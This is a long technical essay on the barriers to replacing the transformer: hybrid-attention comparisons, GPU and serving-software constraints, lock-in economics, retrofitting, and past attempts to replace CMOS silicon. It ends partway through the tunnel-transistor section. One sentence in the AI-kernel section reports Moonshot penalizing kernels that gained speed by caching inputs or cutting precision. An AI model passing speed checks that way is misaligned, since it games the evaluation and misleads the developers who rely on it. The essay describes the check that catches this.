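Other pairs of models are less cleanly matched than they appear. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* that Olmo 3, the transformer Ai2 compared with Olmo Hybrid, already uses sliding-window attention in three quarters of its layers. Ai2's comparison is therefore mainly between recurrent layers and sliding-window attention.

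They also compared two small Granite models from IBM, one of which uses Mamba-2 in nine tenths of its layers. The models share a data recipe, though it is unclear how closely IBM matched the rest of their training. The table gives their accuracy at finding hidden items.

| Text | Full attention | Mamba-2 hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| English, 8K tokens | 80.4 | 75.2 |
| English, 64K tokens | 47.2 | 61.6 |
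| Ten other languages, 8K tokens | 71.2 | 52.1 |
| Ten other languages, 64K tokens | 38.1 | 34.9 |

The hybrid would seem much better if tested only on long English texts, but worse if tested only on short texts in other languages.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax learned at considerable expense that benchmarks can miss a model's weaknesses. Its MiniMax-01, a large hybrid released in January 2025, used Lightning Attention in most layers and softmax attention at intervals. During development, the hybrids appeared to match full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, which test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and long-document understanding. But the company's M2 model, released in October 2025, used full attention in every layer.

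In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, M2's head of pretraining, Haohai Sun, explained why MiniMax went back to full attention. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts to reach an answer. His team designed substitute tests for this weakness and revised the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model, and MiniMax had not run that experiment. Immature software for linear attention was another reason to switch back.

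M2's developers also tried sliding windows. They took a model with full attention, restricted part of its attention to a window, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table below shows some of the results MiniMax published. The last four rows show results after fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
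| MATH (mathematics) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, 32K tokens (extracting common words) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, 128K tokens (extracting common words) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB (translating into English from a language explained in the prompt) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
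| XBench-ds (web research) | 58.0 | 63.0 |

The damage from windowed attention did not appear on short tests or at 32K tokens, but it was severe at 128K. The results on agent tasks are more mixed. The 4.5-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is about 22 of its 500 problems, and the windowed model did better on two of the four agent tests in the table. MiniMax tried several mixtures of windowed and full attention and found none good enough.

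People often confuse the two episodes. Scholak's *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), for instance, describes the failed conversion as one to Lightning Attention, but according to both MiniMax's report and Sun, it was to sliding windows. The distinction matters because all the published figures are for sliding windows. MiniMax has described the linear hybrid's deficit in words but given no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large it was.

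The linear attention episode is therefore a credible warning, because the company had every reason to want its hybrid to succeed, but it is not a measurement. It also involved Lightning Attention, an older kind of layer that, unlike Kimi Delta Attention, can neither choose what to forget nor correct what it has stored. It is unknown whether those abilities would have fixed the multi-hop reasoning.

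The window results are solid, but they come from converted models. Sun thinks that the attention heads responsible for retrieval form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. A model trained with windows from the start might learn to do its retrieval elsewhere, as Qiao and colleagues' small hybrids did. MiniMax's later experiments with sparse attention, which led to M3, also suggest that converted models are at a disadvantage, since the model that was sparse from the start scored higher on most tests than the converted one.

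A better conversion might have kept full attention where the model needed it. Sun's team found it nearly impossible to identify all the important heads. Scholak, who works on hybrids himself, replies that a program can learn where to place full attention. In Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron, each layer could switch between several kinds of attention during training, and a search then picked the best arrangement. With 3 full-attention, 7 sliding-window and 26 linear layers, there are about 30.5 billion possible arrangements. But Nvidia had shown this method only on models with 2 to 4 billion weights, and M2 has 230 billion.

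### What Kimi K3's efficiency gain measures

Scholak wrote in October 2025 that nobody knew whether Kimi Linear's results would hold at M2's size. K3, a hybrid more than ten times the size of M2, has since come close to the best closed models, so it is hard to argue that linear hybrids fail at scale. K3's performance is much weaker evidence that replacing attention made the model better. Moonshot has not published a version of K3 with full attention in every layer to compare it with, and the roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency it reports over Kimi K2 doesn't replace that comparison.

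In its launch post, Moonshot credits that gain jointly to Kimi Delta Attention, attention residuals, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. It also describes a new activation function, a new way of balancing the experts, and an optimizer that treats each attention head separately.

Efficiency gains multiply, so several modest ones can produce a large total. If five changes each made training 1.2 times as efficient, the combined gain would be $1.2^5\approx2.5$, and the new attention would account for a 20% improvement. The actual gains could be split quite differently among the changes, and some may have contributed nothing.

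Modest contributions would be normal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, cites an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues of five widely adopted changes, including gated feed-forward layers, rotary position encoding and better tokenizers. Together, the five changes contributed less than a factor of 1.5.

Comparing two models at a single point also can't show whether the 2.5-fold advantage is constant or grows with scale. Most of the changes on Moonshot's list don't depend on linear attention. A developer who kept full attention could adopt the sparser experts, the optimizer, the data recipe and even the attention residuals, and get a good part of the same gain with a transformer.

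## How hardware, software and know-how slow a replacement

Even a design that scales well has to run on chips and software that companies built for transformers, and the engineers who adopt it have usually spent years learning to train transformers. Both facts make switching more expensive.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers knew the standard training method, backpropagation, by the 1980s, but large networks remained impractical until people began running them on graphics chips (GPUs) designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 1,000 machines to train a network with a billion weights. A year later, a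 team from Stanford and Nvidia needed only three machines with GPUs to train one that size.

Łukasz Kaiser replies that early chips suited the transformer badly too. The first transformers trained on Nvidia's P100, which lacked the Tensor Cores (units that only multiply matrices) of later chips. Kaiser is right that a design can win on imperfect hardware, but the P100 still suited the transformer better than it suited the recurrent networks of 2017, which had to work through a text in order. Chipmakers have since designed their products with transformers in mind, and Nvidia's H100 has a feature called the Transformer Engine.

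### Keeping a GPU busy

How well a program suits a GPU depends largely on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. An H100 needs an intensity of about 295 to stay fully busy. Multiplying two matrices of $n$ by $n$ numbers takes about $2n^3$ operations. At two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves $6n^2$ bytes, so the intensity is

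$$\frac{2n^3}{6n^2}=\frac{n}{3}.$$

With $n=4{,}096$, the intensity is about 1,365, more than enough to keep the chip busy. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector has an intensity of about 1, because the program uses each number in the matrix only once.

When a recurrent layer generates text, its speed is limited by memory bandwidth. For a state of $D$ by $D$ numbers, SemiAnalysis counts about $7D^2$ operations and $8D^2$ bytes per token, or 0.875 operations per byte. Enlarging the state doesn't raise this ratio, because operations and bytes grow in proportion. Attention can perform many more operations per byte if many heads share a cache. In Kimi K3's latent-attention layers, 96 heads read the same 576 stored numbers per token, giving about 180 operations per byte.

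Training and prompt reading would also be slow if a recurrent layer processed one token at a time. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that Tensor Cores can't speed up such small updates. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with Tensor Cores and 67 trillion without them. Moonshot's FlashKDA kernels for Kimi Delta Attention therefore process tokens in chunks of 16, so a million-token text takes 62,500 sequential steps instead of a million.

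Moonshot also changed the model to suit the chip. Within each chunk, the fast method divides keys by the accumulated decay, and the result can overflow if that decay is too close to zero. Kimi Linear allowed this, so its program needed a slow workaround. K3 avoids the overflow by keeping every decay factor at or above $e^{-5}$, about 0.0067, which also limits how quickly the model can forget. Over 16 tokens, the largest possible result of the division is then $e^{80}$, about $5.5\times10^{34}$. The kernels' 16-bit format goes up to about $3.4\times10^{38}$, which a chunk of 18 tokens could exceed.

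### FlashAttention

Attention used to waste a lot of time moving data to and from memory as well. A simple program writes the whole grid of scores to the GPU's main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights and then reads those back. For 8,192 tokens, one head's grid takes 134 MB at 16 bits per number, while its queries, keys, values and outputs together take about 8 MB.

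Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford solved this in 2022 with FlashAttention, which handles the keys and values in small blocks and keeps the scores in fast memory on the chip. The difficulty is that the softmax divides by a total over all the scores. FlashAttention therefore keeps three things for each query: the highest score so far ($m$), the running total ($\ell$) and the output so far ($o$). It combines the results of two blocks as follows, with $m$ as the larger of $m_1$ and $m_2$:

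$$\ell=e^{m_1-m}\ell_1+e^{m_2-m}\ell_2,\qquad o=\frac{e^{m_1-m}\ell_1o_1+e^{m_2-m}\ell_2o_2}{\ell}.$$

This gives the same answer as the ordinary softmax, apart from rounding. Dao and colleagues reported that it made training GPT-2 up to three times as fast. They also pointed out that many approximate forms of attention did less arithmetic but were no faster in practice. FlashAttention therefore removed much of the reason to switch, at least for texts of ordinary length. (Dao went on to co-invent Mamba the following year.)

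Software built for transformers also helps any new model that resembles earlier ones. A user's forum post, *Minimax m3 support*, notes that the serving program vLLM could run MiniMax's M2 models on release day because their full attention worked with existing FlashAttention kernels. M3 needed new kernels for its sparse attention, so even a modified form of attention can require some of the software work that replacing the transformer would.

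### Serving software built around a KV cache

When Sun explained M2's return to full attention, he listed three problems that a service based on linear attention would have to solve: prefix caching, speculative decoding and storing the state at low precision. In theory, linear attention becomes more efficient than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but he expected a real service to approach that point only after solving these problems. K3's developers faced all three about nine months after M2's release.

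The problems have a common cause. LMSYS explains that serving software relies on KV cache entries never changing, but a Kimi Delta Attention layer overwrites its state at every token.

Prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when requests begin with the same text, matters most for agents, because they send a long and growing history with each request. For example, codepointer describes a coding request with 400,000 old tokens and 4,000 new ones. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $3.00 per million uncached ones, so the input would cost about $0.13 if the old tokens were still cached and $1.21 if they were not. Moonshot reports a cache hit rate above 90% for coding.

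vLLM (2026) describes this as the hardest part of supporting K3, since a service can resume only from a saved copy of the recurrent state. The copies are so large that the software kept them in memory blocks that each covered thousands of tokens, and it could reuse work only up to the edge of a block. Two requests could share almost their entire text and still reuse nothing.

vLLM and Moonshot redesigned the cache so that a match can end partway through a block. The software then copies the saved state before the new request overwrites it. In addition to saving states at regular intervals and at the ends of prompts, the program can save the state at the end of any other shared opening the second time that opening appears. As vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains, this avoids spending memory on text that no other request will repeat.

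In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. If the large model rejects some of the drafted tokens, a transformer can discard their cache entries, but a recurrent model has already mixed them into its state. The simplest remedy is to save a copy of the state after each drafted token, but with eight tokens to check, K3 would need about 3.5 GB per conversation. LMSYS instead saves the inputs to each update and recomputes the state from the accepted tokens, which takes 1/32 of the memory. An early version calculated one gate with a slightly different formula, which made the state gradually drift from its correct value even though all the outputs looked correct.

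Low-precision storage is harder for a recurrent state because rounding errors can build up. A service rounds each KV cache entry only once, and vLLM can store much of K3.1 Pro's cache in 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. But a recurrent layer stores a new version of its state after every token. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has no numbers between 1 and about 1.008, so an entry of 1 stays at 1 even if the model adds 0.001 to it a thousand times. vLLM keeps K3's recurrent matrices in 32-bit numbers, so this problem remains the least settled of the three.

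Even dividing up the memory became harder. With K3 spread over eight GPUs, LMSYS counts 54 MB of recurrent state per conversation on each GPU, plus 27 KB of KV cache per token. Its software used to set aside a separate area for each, so one could fill up while the other still had space. LMSYS now offers a single area that both kinds of data fill from opposite ends.

All this took considerable outside help. Nvidia and AMD both contributed kernels, and Moonshot released the weights later than the model itself, partly to give vLLM time to prepare. vLLM reports 118 tokens per second for one user, or 370 with speculative decoding. LMSYS raised K3's speed from 44 to about 113 tokens per second through 15 rounds of improvements, before adding speculative decoding.

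Later adopters can reuse much of this work, since vLLM's new cache also serves other hybrids. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, from November 2026, describes a model with Kimi Delta Attention in three of every four layers. In *FlashKDA Compatibility Wrapper (flash_kda)*, the chipmaker Moore Threads offers software that lets programs written for FlashKDA run on its processors. Some gaps remain. For example, LMCache's guide to Kimi K3 lists the tool's cache compression method as unsupported.

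### Know-how

Published software doesn't include everything a developer needs to know. Sun reports that architectures respond differently to the choice of data and optimizer, so an experiment run on last month's data can give the opposite result on today's. A team that has spent years tuning transformers may underestimate a new design because it tests the design with settings that suit transformers.

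Some problems appear only late in development. MiniMax ran into serious precision problems while training its earlier hybrid, M1, with reinforcement learning. The company's standard tests had also missed a weakness, and Sun notes that tests on harder tasks need far more computation to produce clear results. Developers of a new architecture have to learn which tests are reliable as well as how to train it.

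Experienced staff matter for the same reason. According to codepointer, Moonshot has published the FlashKDA kernels for reading prompts but not those for generating text or for the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights during training. Other open kernels exist, but a company that wants to match Moonshot's speed needs people who can write very good ones.

### Chips built for one architecture

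Some companies have designed chips specifically for transformers. The startup Etched announced one, called Sohu, in June 2024 and said a server with eight of the chips would generate more than 500,000 tokens per second with a Llama model of 70 billion weights. It also said Sohu could not run recurrent networks. Its chief executive, Gavin Uberti, acknowledged the company would fail if transformers went away.

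Etched reportedly raised about $500 million in January 2026, but it had not published independent benchmarks of its Sohu chip by then. There is therefore better evidence that investors are confident in Sohu than that it has an advantage in use. The chip's narrow design is also risky, since Sohu would presumably struggle with K3's recurrent layers.

Companies with unconventional hardware also have reason to adapt to the transformer. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduces models for Z1, a chip whose basic elements switch randomly between two states. Extropic designed Z1T to resemble a transformer because transformers account for so much of today's computing demand, though it expects such hardware to lead eventually to entirely new kinds of models. Each output in Z1T's sparse layers depends on only four inputs, and a conventional chip handles the operations Z1 can't perform.

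Extropic estimates that Z1 is more than 100 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. The estimate applies to unusual, very sparse models, so it doesn't show that Z1 could run a leading language model that efficiently.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how early adoption can decide a contest between technologies. Suppose buyers arrive one at a time and choose between A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and the preference is worth 10 to each of them. Every earlier adopter of a technology also adds 0.5 to its value, for example by contributing software or training staff. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ adopters so far, a buyer who prefers B will still choose A if

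$$0.5\,n_A>10+0.5\,n_B,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad n_A-n_B>20.$$

Once A leads by 21 buyers, every later buyer chooses A. If buyers arrive in random order, the lead goes up and down like the score in a series of coin tosses until one technology locks in, which takes 441 buyers on average in this example.

Luck matters less when one technology is more popular. If 55% of buyers prefer B, A wins only about 1.5% of the time from an even start. If A begins with a lead of 15 buyers, its chance rises to about 30%.

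A rival can overcome even the transformer's huge lead. If each adopter adds half a unit to a technology's value and A leads by 100 adopters, a buyer will choose B when B's other advantages are worth more than 50 units. This is essentially why Llion Jones thinks a successor has to be much better than the transformer.

A challenger can also share the incumbent's benefits. If a fraction $s$ of the value that each adopter adds carries over to the other technology, the lead needed for lock-in becomes

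$$\frac{20}{1-s}.$$

With $s=0.8$ it rises from 20 to 100. Hybrids benefit because they keep the transformer's feed-forward layers, training data and much of its software. A more radical design such as the Continuous Thought Machine can reuse much less, so the same lead is harder for it to overcome.

### QWERTY and its critics

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout had spread because typists learned the layout employers used, and employers bought the machines their typists knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched to it. David cited US Navy experiments in which its greater speed soon repaid the cost of retraining.

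Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study poorly controlled and reported that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a better experiment from 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak did no better than those given more practice on QWERTY. If Dvorak was hardly better, typists and employers lost little by staying with QWERTY.

Their objection doesn't refute Arthur's mathematics, but it means that anyone claiming harmful lock-in must show that the alternative is better by more than the cost of switching. The matched comparisons of language models don't yet show this for any purely recurrent design. The evidence for hybrids is stronger, and several large developers have switched to them.

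Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that the owner of a better technology has good reason to help people adopt it. Moonshot did this when it gave its caching code to vLLM. The market for large models also differs from the typewriter market, because a single developer can pay for its own kernels and train its own staff without waiting for thousands of other buyers to switch.

### Retrofitting a trained transformer

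A developer can also avoid much of the cost of switching by converting a transformer it already has. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that copying the compatible weights takes far less data than training from scratch. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, describe a typical procedure from Amazon's cloud division:

1. Choose which attention layers to replace and keep the rest.
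2. Copy the transformer's weights into the new model, including the query, key and value weights of the replaced layers.
3. Train each recurrent layer to imitate the output of the attention layer it replaces.
4. Train the whole model to predict the next token.

Replacing half of Qwen3-8B's attention layers with recurrent ones took fewer than 150 billion tokens of training, compared with 36 trillion for the original pretraining. The change halved the KV cache and made generation up to 2.3 times as fast.

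Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that their 32-billion-weight hybrid scored 63.0 on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 59.2 for the original transformer, Qwen3-32B, and 64.1 for the same transformer with equivalent fine-tuning. The extra training therefore accounts for the hybrid's 3.8-point gain over the original, and the estimated loss from conversion is about one point. On long documents, the hybrids trailed similarly trained transformers by up to about 5%.

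The study also compared recurrent layers with sliding windows of 512 tokens. Hybrids with recurrent layers did at least 5.5% better on long documents, even though the windows used two to four times as much memory. This is good evidence that recurrence helps a retrofit that keeps half its attention layers, but retrofits without full attention have often done worse than simple windows.

Other methods need much less training. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) used 2.3 billion tokens to convert small Qwen3 models, compared with 400 billion for Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron. The converted models kept attention in the quarter of the layers where removing it damaged recall most. The table shows results for a model with 1.7 billion weights, which the conversion made about a tenth larger. The last four columns give the percentage of hidden items that each version found.

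| Version | Common-sense tests | 8K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 58.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 38.6 |
| Attention in the best quarter of layers | 55.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 79.9 |
| Attention in evenly spaced layers | 54.0 | 78.1 | 68.2 | 73.5 | 61.9 |
| No attention | 56.0 | 64.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The version without attention does fine on the common-sense tests but is useless for long texts. The hybrid beats the original at 128K tokens largely because Chen and colleagues removed position encoding from its attention layers. Restoring the encoding lowers the hybrid's score from 79.9 to 19.7.

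Choosing which layers keep full attention also takes far fewer training tokens than it did. Sun's team couldn't identify all the attention heads that M2 needed. In *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give each layer a trainable setting for its mix of full and linear attention. They freeze all the model's weights and train only these settings on retrieval tasks, with a small penalty for using full attention, then keep full attention in the layers whose settings favor it most. This takes 20 million tokens, compared with the 50 billion they report for Jet-Nemotron's search.

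Retrofitting still has serious limits. Converting a transformer directly to Mamba often loses much of the original's ability, according to *Attention to Mamba* (2026), which converts to linear attention first. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) reports that existing methods usually preserve quality on short texts but that performance typically collapses on long reasoning. The Amazon hybrids avoided such a collapse, perhaps because they kept half their attention layers. Chen and colleagues also warn that conversion may weaken what a model learned after pretraining, including how to follow instructions and behave safely.

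These methods make it easier to move from a transformer to a hybrid, but they also make trained transformers more valuable, because every retrofit starts with one. They help much less with a design that can't reuse a transformer's weights.

### AI that writes kernels

AI may reduce the software barrier more broadly. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of its team's kernel optimization late in the model's development. Moonshot also tested several models on four kernel tasks, including Kimi Delta Attention, and gave each model up to 24 hours. K3 performed about as well as Claude Fable 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These are Moonshot's own results, but kernel writing suits AI because a program can measure the speed of each attempt and check its output against a known answer.

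The checks have to be strict. According to codepointer, during K3's training Moonshot penalized kernels that gained speed by storing earlier inputs or reducing precision. A simple test would miss the kind of bug that LMSYS found in its own software.

Automated kernel writing helps transformers too, but they probably have less to gain. FlashAttention-3, released in 2024, already reached about 75% of the H100's maximum speed, so no kernel could compute attention more than about a third faster on the same chip. A new kind of layer often starts with much slower software. If AI can write good kernels for it in days, a small laboratory could test an unusual design at close to its full speed without hiring a team of GPU specialists.

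## Attempts to replace CMOS silicon

Chips have a longer history of challenges to a dominant design than neural networks do. Nearly every processor, including the GPUs that train transformers, uses CMOS, a method of building logic circuits from complementary pairs of silicon transistors. Since the 1960s, companies and governments have spent heavily on other kinds of switches meant to be faster or use less power. The earliest competed mainly with bipolar transistors, the silicon technology that CMOS later displaced. Several alternatives work, but none has replaced silicon in general-purpose computers.

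### How a CMOS gate works

A transistor in a logic chip acts as a switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines whether current can flow through a channel between two others. An n-type transistor conducts when the gate voltage is high, and a p-type transistor conducts when it is low.

The simplest CMOS circuit, an inverter, has one p-type and one n-type transistor. The p-type transistor connects the output to the power supply, the n-type transistor connects it to ground, and both respond to the same input. When the input is high, the n-type transistor conducts and pulls the output to zero. When the input is low, the p-type transistor conducts and raises the output to the full supply voltage. Circuits for AND, OR and other operations use several transistors of each type but work the same way.

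One of the two transistors is always off, so there is no open path from the supply to ground, and an idle gate draws very little current. It uses energy mainly when it switches, because it has to charge or drain the wires and transistors connected to its output. Charging a capacitance $C$ to a voltage $V$ takes $CV^2$ of energy from the supply. Half of this turns into heat immediately and the other half when the circuit drains the charge again. If a circuit charges and drains a fraction $\alpha$ of its capacitance in each of $f$ clock cycles per second, its switching power is

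$$P=\alpha\,C\,V^2 f.$$

Halving a chip's voltage reduces its power use to a quarter at the same clock speed. For decades, chipmakers lowered the voltage as they made transistors smaller.

### The 60-millivolt limit

A transistor that is off still leaks a little. The gate controls an energy barrier in the channel, and heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get over it. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. Reducing the current tenfold takes a change in gate voltage of at least

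$$\frac{kT}{q}\ln 10\approx 60\ \text{millivolts}$$

at room temperature, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the absolute temperature and $q$ the charge of an electron. Real transistors need more than this minimum, as In Compliance Magazine's *Why Tunnel FETs?* points out.

An ideal transistor that turns on at 300 millivolts leaks a hundred-thousandth of its threshold current when there is no voltage on its gate. Lowering the threshold to 180 millivolts would make it leak 100 times as much, and the total would be significant in a chip with billions of transistors. The threshold therefore has to stay fairly high, and the supply voltage has to stay well above it for the transistor to switch quickly. *A Review of Tunnel Field-Effect Transistors* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best conventional transistors still need a voltage swing of at least 0.7 volts.

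This limit follows from the way electrons enter the channel, so no improvement to the conventional transistor can get around it at room temperature. It has driven much of the search for a successor since the early 2000s, whereas earlier challengers were developed mostly to increase speed.

### Keyes's criteria

Robert Keyes, a physicist at IBM, explained in 1985 why a fast switch is not necessarily a useful one. His article in *Science*, "What Makes a Good Computer Device?", set out what a device must do before anyone can build a computer from millions of them. Spencer (1986), in *computer devices*, summarized the requirements for an online discussion group. The main ones are:

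- Gain. A small change at the input has to produce a larger change at the output, so that one device can drive several others.
- Restored signal levels. Each gate has to turn a slightly degraded 0 or 1 back into a clean one.
- Separation of input from output. What happens at the output must not disturb the input.
- Tolerance of variation. The circuit has to work even though mass-produced devices are never identical.

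A good device also switches in both directions without a separate reset and can turn a 1 into a 0.

Restoration is essential because small losses accumulate. A signal that loses 1% of its strength in every gate has only 37% left after 100 gates. A CMOS gate prevents this by connecting its output to the supply or to ground, so small errors at the input disappear.

Many alternative devices rely on threshold logic, which adds up the inputs and compares the total with a fixed value. This makes variation in the signals a serious problem. A gate that calculates AND for three inputs has to distinguish a total of 3 from a total of 2. If each signal can be off by 20%, three weak signals add up to 2.4, and so do two strong ones. With ten inputs, an error of about 5% is enough to make the two totals indistinguishable.

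Keyes drew up the list after transistors had won, and it describes them rather well, so it is not a neutral forecast. But the reasons behind it would apply to any switch. In *Component variability as a limit in digital electronics* (2008), Keyes blamed variation for the failure of several heavily funded rivals, including Josephson junctions.

### IBM's Josephson computer

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by a very thin insulator. Pairs of electrons tunnel through the insulator without resistance, so there is no voltage across the junction. Above a certain current, the junction switches to a state with a small voltage, and the two states can represent 0 and 1. Because the voltages are low, the junction switches very quickly and produces little heat.

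*Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) recounts IBM's attempt to build a computer from Josephson junctions. Juri Matisoo, an IBM researcher, began work on them in the mid-1960s and soon had one that switched in less than a nanosecond. The National Security Agency, which wanted faster computers for breaking Soviet codes, agreed in 1972 to pay about a quarter of the cost. By the early 1980s, the program employed about 125 people and cost around $20 million a year.

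In 1980, IBM asked a team of silicon and superconductor specialists led by Emerson Pugh to look 15 years ahead. They estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a bipolar silicon chip producing the same amount of heat. If silicon became 20% faster each year, a six-year delay in development would cancel a threefold advantage.

The team also worried about punch-through, in which a gate occasionally failed to reset. Every gate had to reset at the end of each clock cycle, so a machine with 100,000 gates and a billion cycles per second would perform about $8.6\times10^{18}$ resets a day. Even one failure in $10^{18}$ would cause several errors daily.

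Later in 1980, 12 of the 15 members of a review group voted to cancel the program. Joseph Logue, one of the other three, thought poor management might be to blame and took over for two years. He gave manufacturing a higher priority and had a pilot production line built. A second study by Pugh then found that fixing punch-through would make the chips slower, and that the memory cells probably couldn't shrink much further. IBM canceled the program on September 23, 1983, after spending about $250 million in 2016 dollars.

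Josephson junctions do poorly on Keyes's criteria. Their gain is low, they need a reset, and small differences in manufacturing can stop them from switching. The circuits also had to operate in liquid helium, which made it hard to remove even the little heat they produced. Silicon has a great advantage in manufacturing because it oxidizes to form an excellent insulator, silicon dioxide. Matisoo had to find other ways to make an insulating layer that was thin enough for tunneling but had no holes.

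IBM could not reasonably have been expected to foresee all this from the beginning. In 1975, Keyes himself had called superconducting devices "the most likely candidate" for a much larger and faster computer. Japan continued its own government program until 1989, and its Electrotechnical Laboratory built a complete four-chip computer with 26,000 junctions. Tech Monitor reported that the machine could run a billion instructions per second on a fraction of the usual power. A small Josephson computer was therefore possible, but Mody writes that the Japanese program reached the same conclusion as IBM's, that silicon had improved too fast to catch.

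### Gallium arsenide and the Cray-3

Gallium arsenide was a more conventional choice. Electrons move faster in it than in silicon, and engineers can use it to make ordinary transistors, which have gain and keep input and output well separated. Seymour Cray, the leading designer of supercomputers, chose it for the Cray-3, which he intended to be ten times as fast as the Cray-2, according to the Computer History Museum's *Smaller and Faster*.

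Keyes had already identified the likely problems. Gallium arsenide has no natural oxide as good as silicon's. The threshold voltage of a gallium arsenide transistor depends heavily on the composition and thickness of one thin layer, so variation is hard to control. Its speed advantage over silicon also shrinks as transistors get smaller.

Cray Research began the project in 1985. In 1989 it decided the machine was too risky and spun off a new company, Cray Computer Corporation, with a $100 million investment. The new company had to acquire its own chip factory and use special robots to assemble the tightly packed modules. The Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray* reports that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory canceled a $30 million order in December 1991, after the company missed a testing deadline. Livermore chose a C-90 from Cray Research instead.

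The company did get the Cray-3 to work. In May 1993 it lent one to the National Center for Atmospheric Research, whose page *CCC Cray-3* gives the clock speed as 480 MHz, the fastest of any supercomputer then available. But nobody bought one, and the company filed for bankruptcy in March 1995. It had spent more than $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Genius Hits Snag* (1995).

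A faster clock had not produced a clearly better machine. Smith (1995), in *CASH-STARVED CRAY COMPUTER CLOSES, SEEKS CHAPTER 11*, notes that the C-90 reached the market at about the same time and performed similarly. Computers with many cheap microprocessors were also improving. Each of their processors cost tens of thousands of dollars, while each of Cray's cost a couple of million. Competitors could also spread their costs over hundreds of machines a year, while Cray could expect to sell a dozen or so.

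Gallium arsenide passed most of Keyes's tests as a device but failed commercially. The computer designer Gordon Bell described the disadvantage of departing from mainstream technology: "You have to make all the inventions yourself and fund them yourself." IMEC (2011), a Belgian chip research center, later specified that any successor must beat the CMOS available when the new chips go into production, at the same cost or less. The Cray-3, a gallium arsenide computer, would have been far more attractive if it had competed only with the machines of 1985.

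### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a tube about a nanometer wide. In a nanotube transistor, many of these tubes form the channel, and a gate controls them, as in CMOS. MIT News reported in 2019 that these transistors could be around ten times as energy-efficient as silicon ones and much faster.

In 2013, Max Shulaker and colleagues at Stanford published the first nanotube computer, which had 178 transistors and processed one bit at a time. Six years later, Shulaker's group at MIT presented RV16X-Nano, a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. It ran standard RISC-V instructions and printed a message beginning "Hello, world!" The group made the processor with equipment and processes from ordinary silicon factories.

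The 16-bit carbon nanotube microprocessor was a major advance on the 2013 machine but was still far behind silicon. Physics World's *Carbon nanotube 16-bit microprocessor takes computing beyond silicon* compares the chip's 1.5-micrometer features to those of Intel's 80386 processor from 1985, which had about 275,000 transistors, nearly 20 times as many as the nanotube chip.

Nanotube transistors have enough gain, but some tubes are metallic and never switch off. In typical batches, about one tube in 10,000 is metallic, while Design & Reuse's *MIT engineers build advanced microprocessor out of carbon nanotubes* reports that advanced circuits would need no more than about one in 100 million. At the typical rate, if each transistor contained ten tubes, RV16X-Nano would have about 14 metallic tubes, and a modern chip with ten billion transistors would have ten million.

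Metallic tubes do more harm in some combinations of gates than in others, so Shulaker's group designed its chip using only combinations that worked well despite them. This relaxed the purity requirement by a factor of 10,000, but it doesn't make the tubes more uniform.

Shulaker said in 2019 that products could be on sale in as little as five years, according to TechSpot's *Existing processors could get a boost from swapping silicon for carbon nanotubes*. Those five years have passed without a nanotube processor that competes with silicon. Communications of the ACM's *Nanoscale Makes a Power Play* now says the approach has "largely stalled out".

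### Tunnel transistors

Tunnel transistors are designed to get below the 60-millivolt limit. In a conventional transistor, the current consists of electrons with enough energy to get over an energy barrier. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through a thin barrier, and the gate controls whether there are energy states on the other side for them to enter. Verreck, Verhulst and Groeseneken explain in *The Tunnel Field-Effect Transistor* that this filters out the most energetic electrons, which cause the leakage in a conventional transistor. The current can therefore fall tenfold when the gate voltage changes by less than 60 millivolts.

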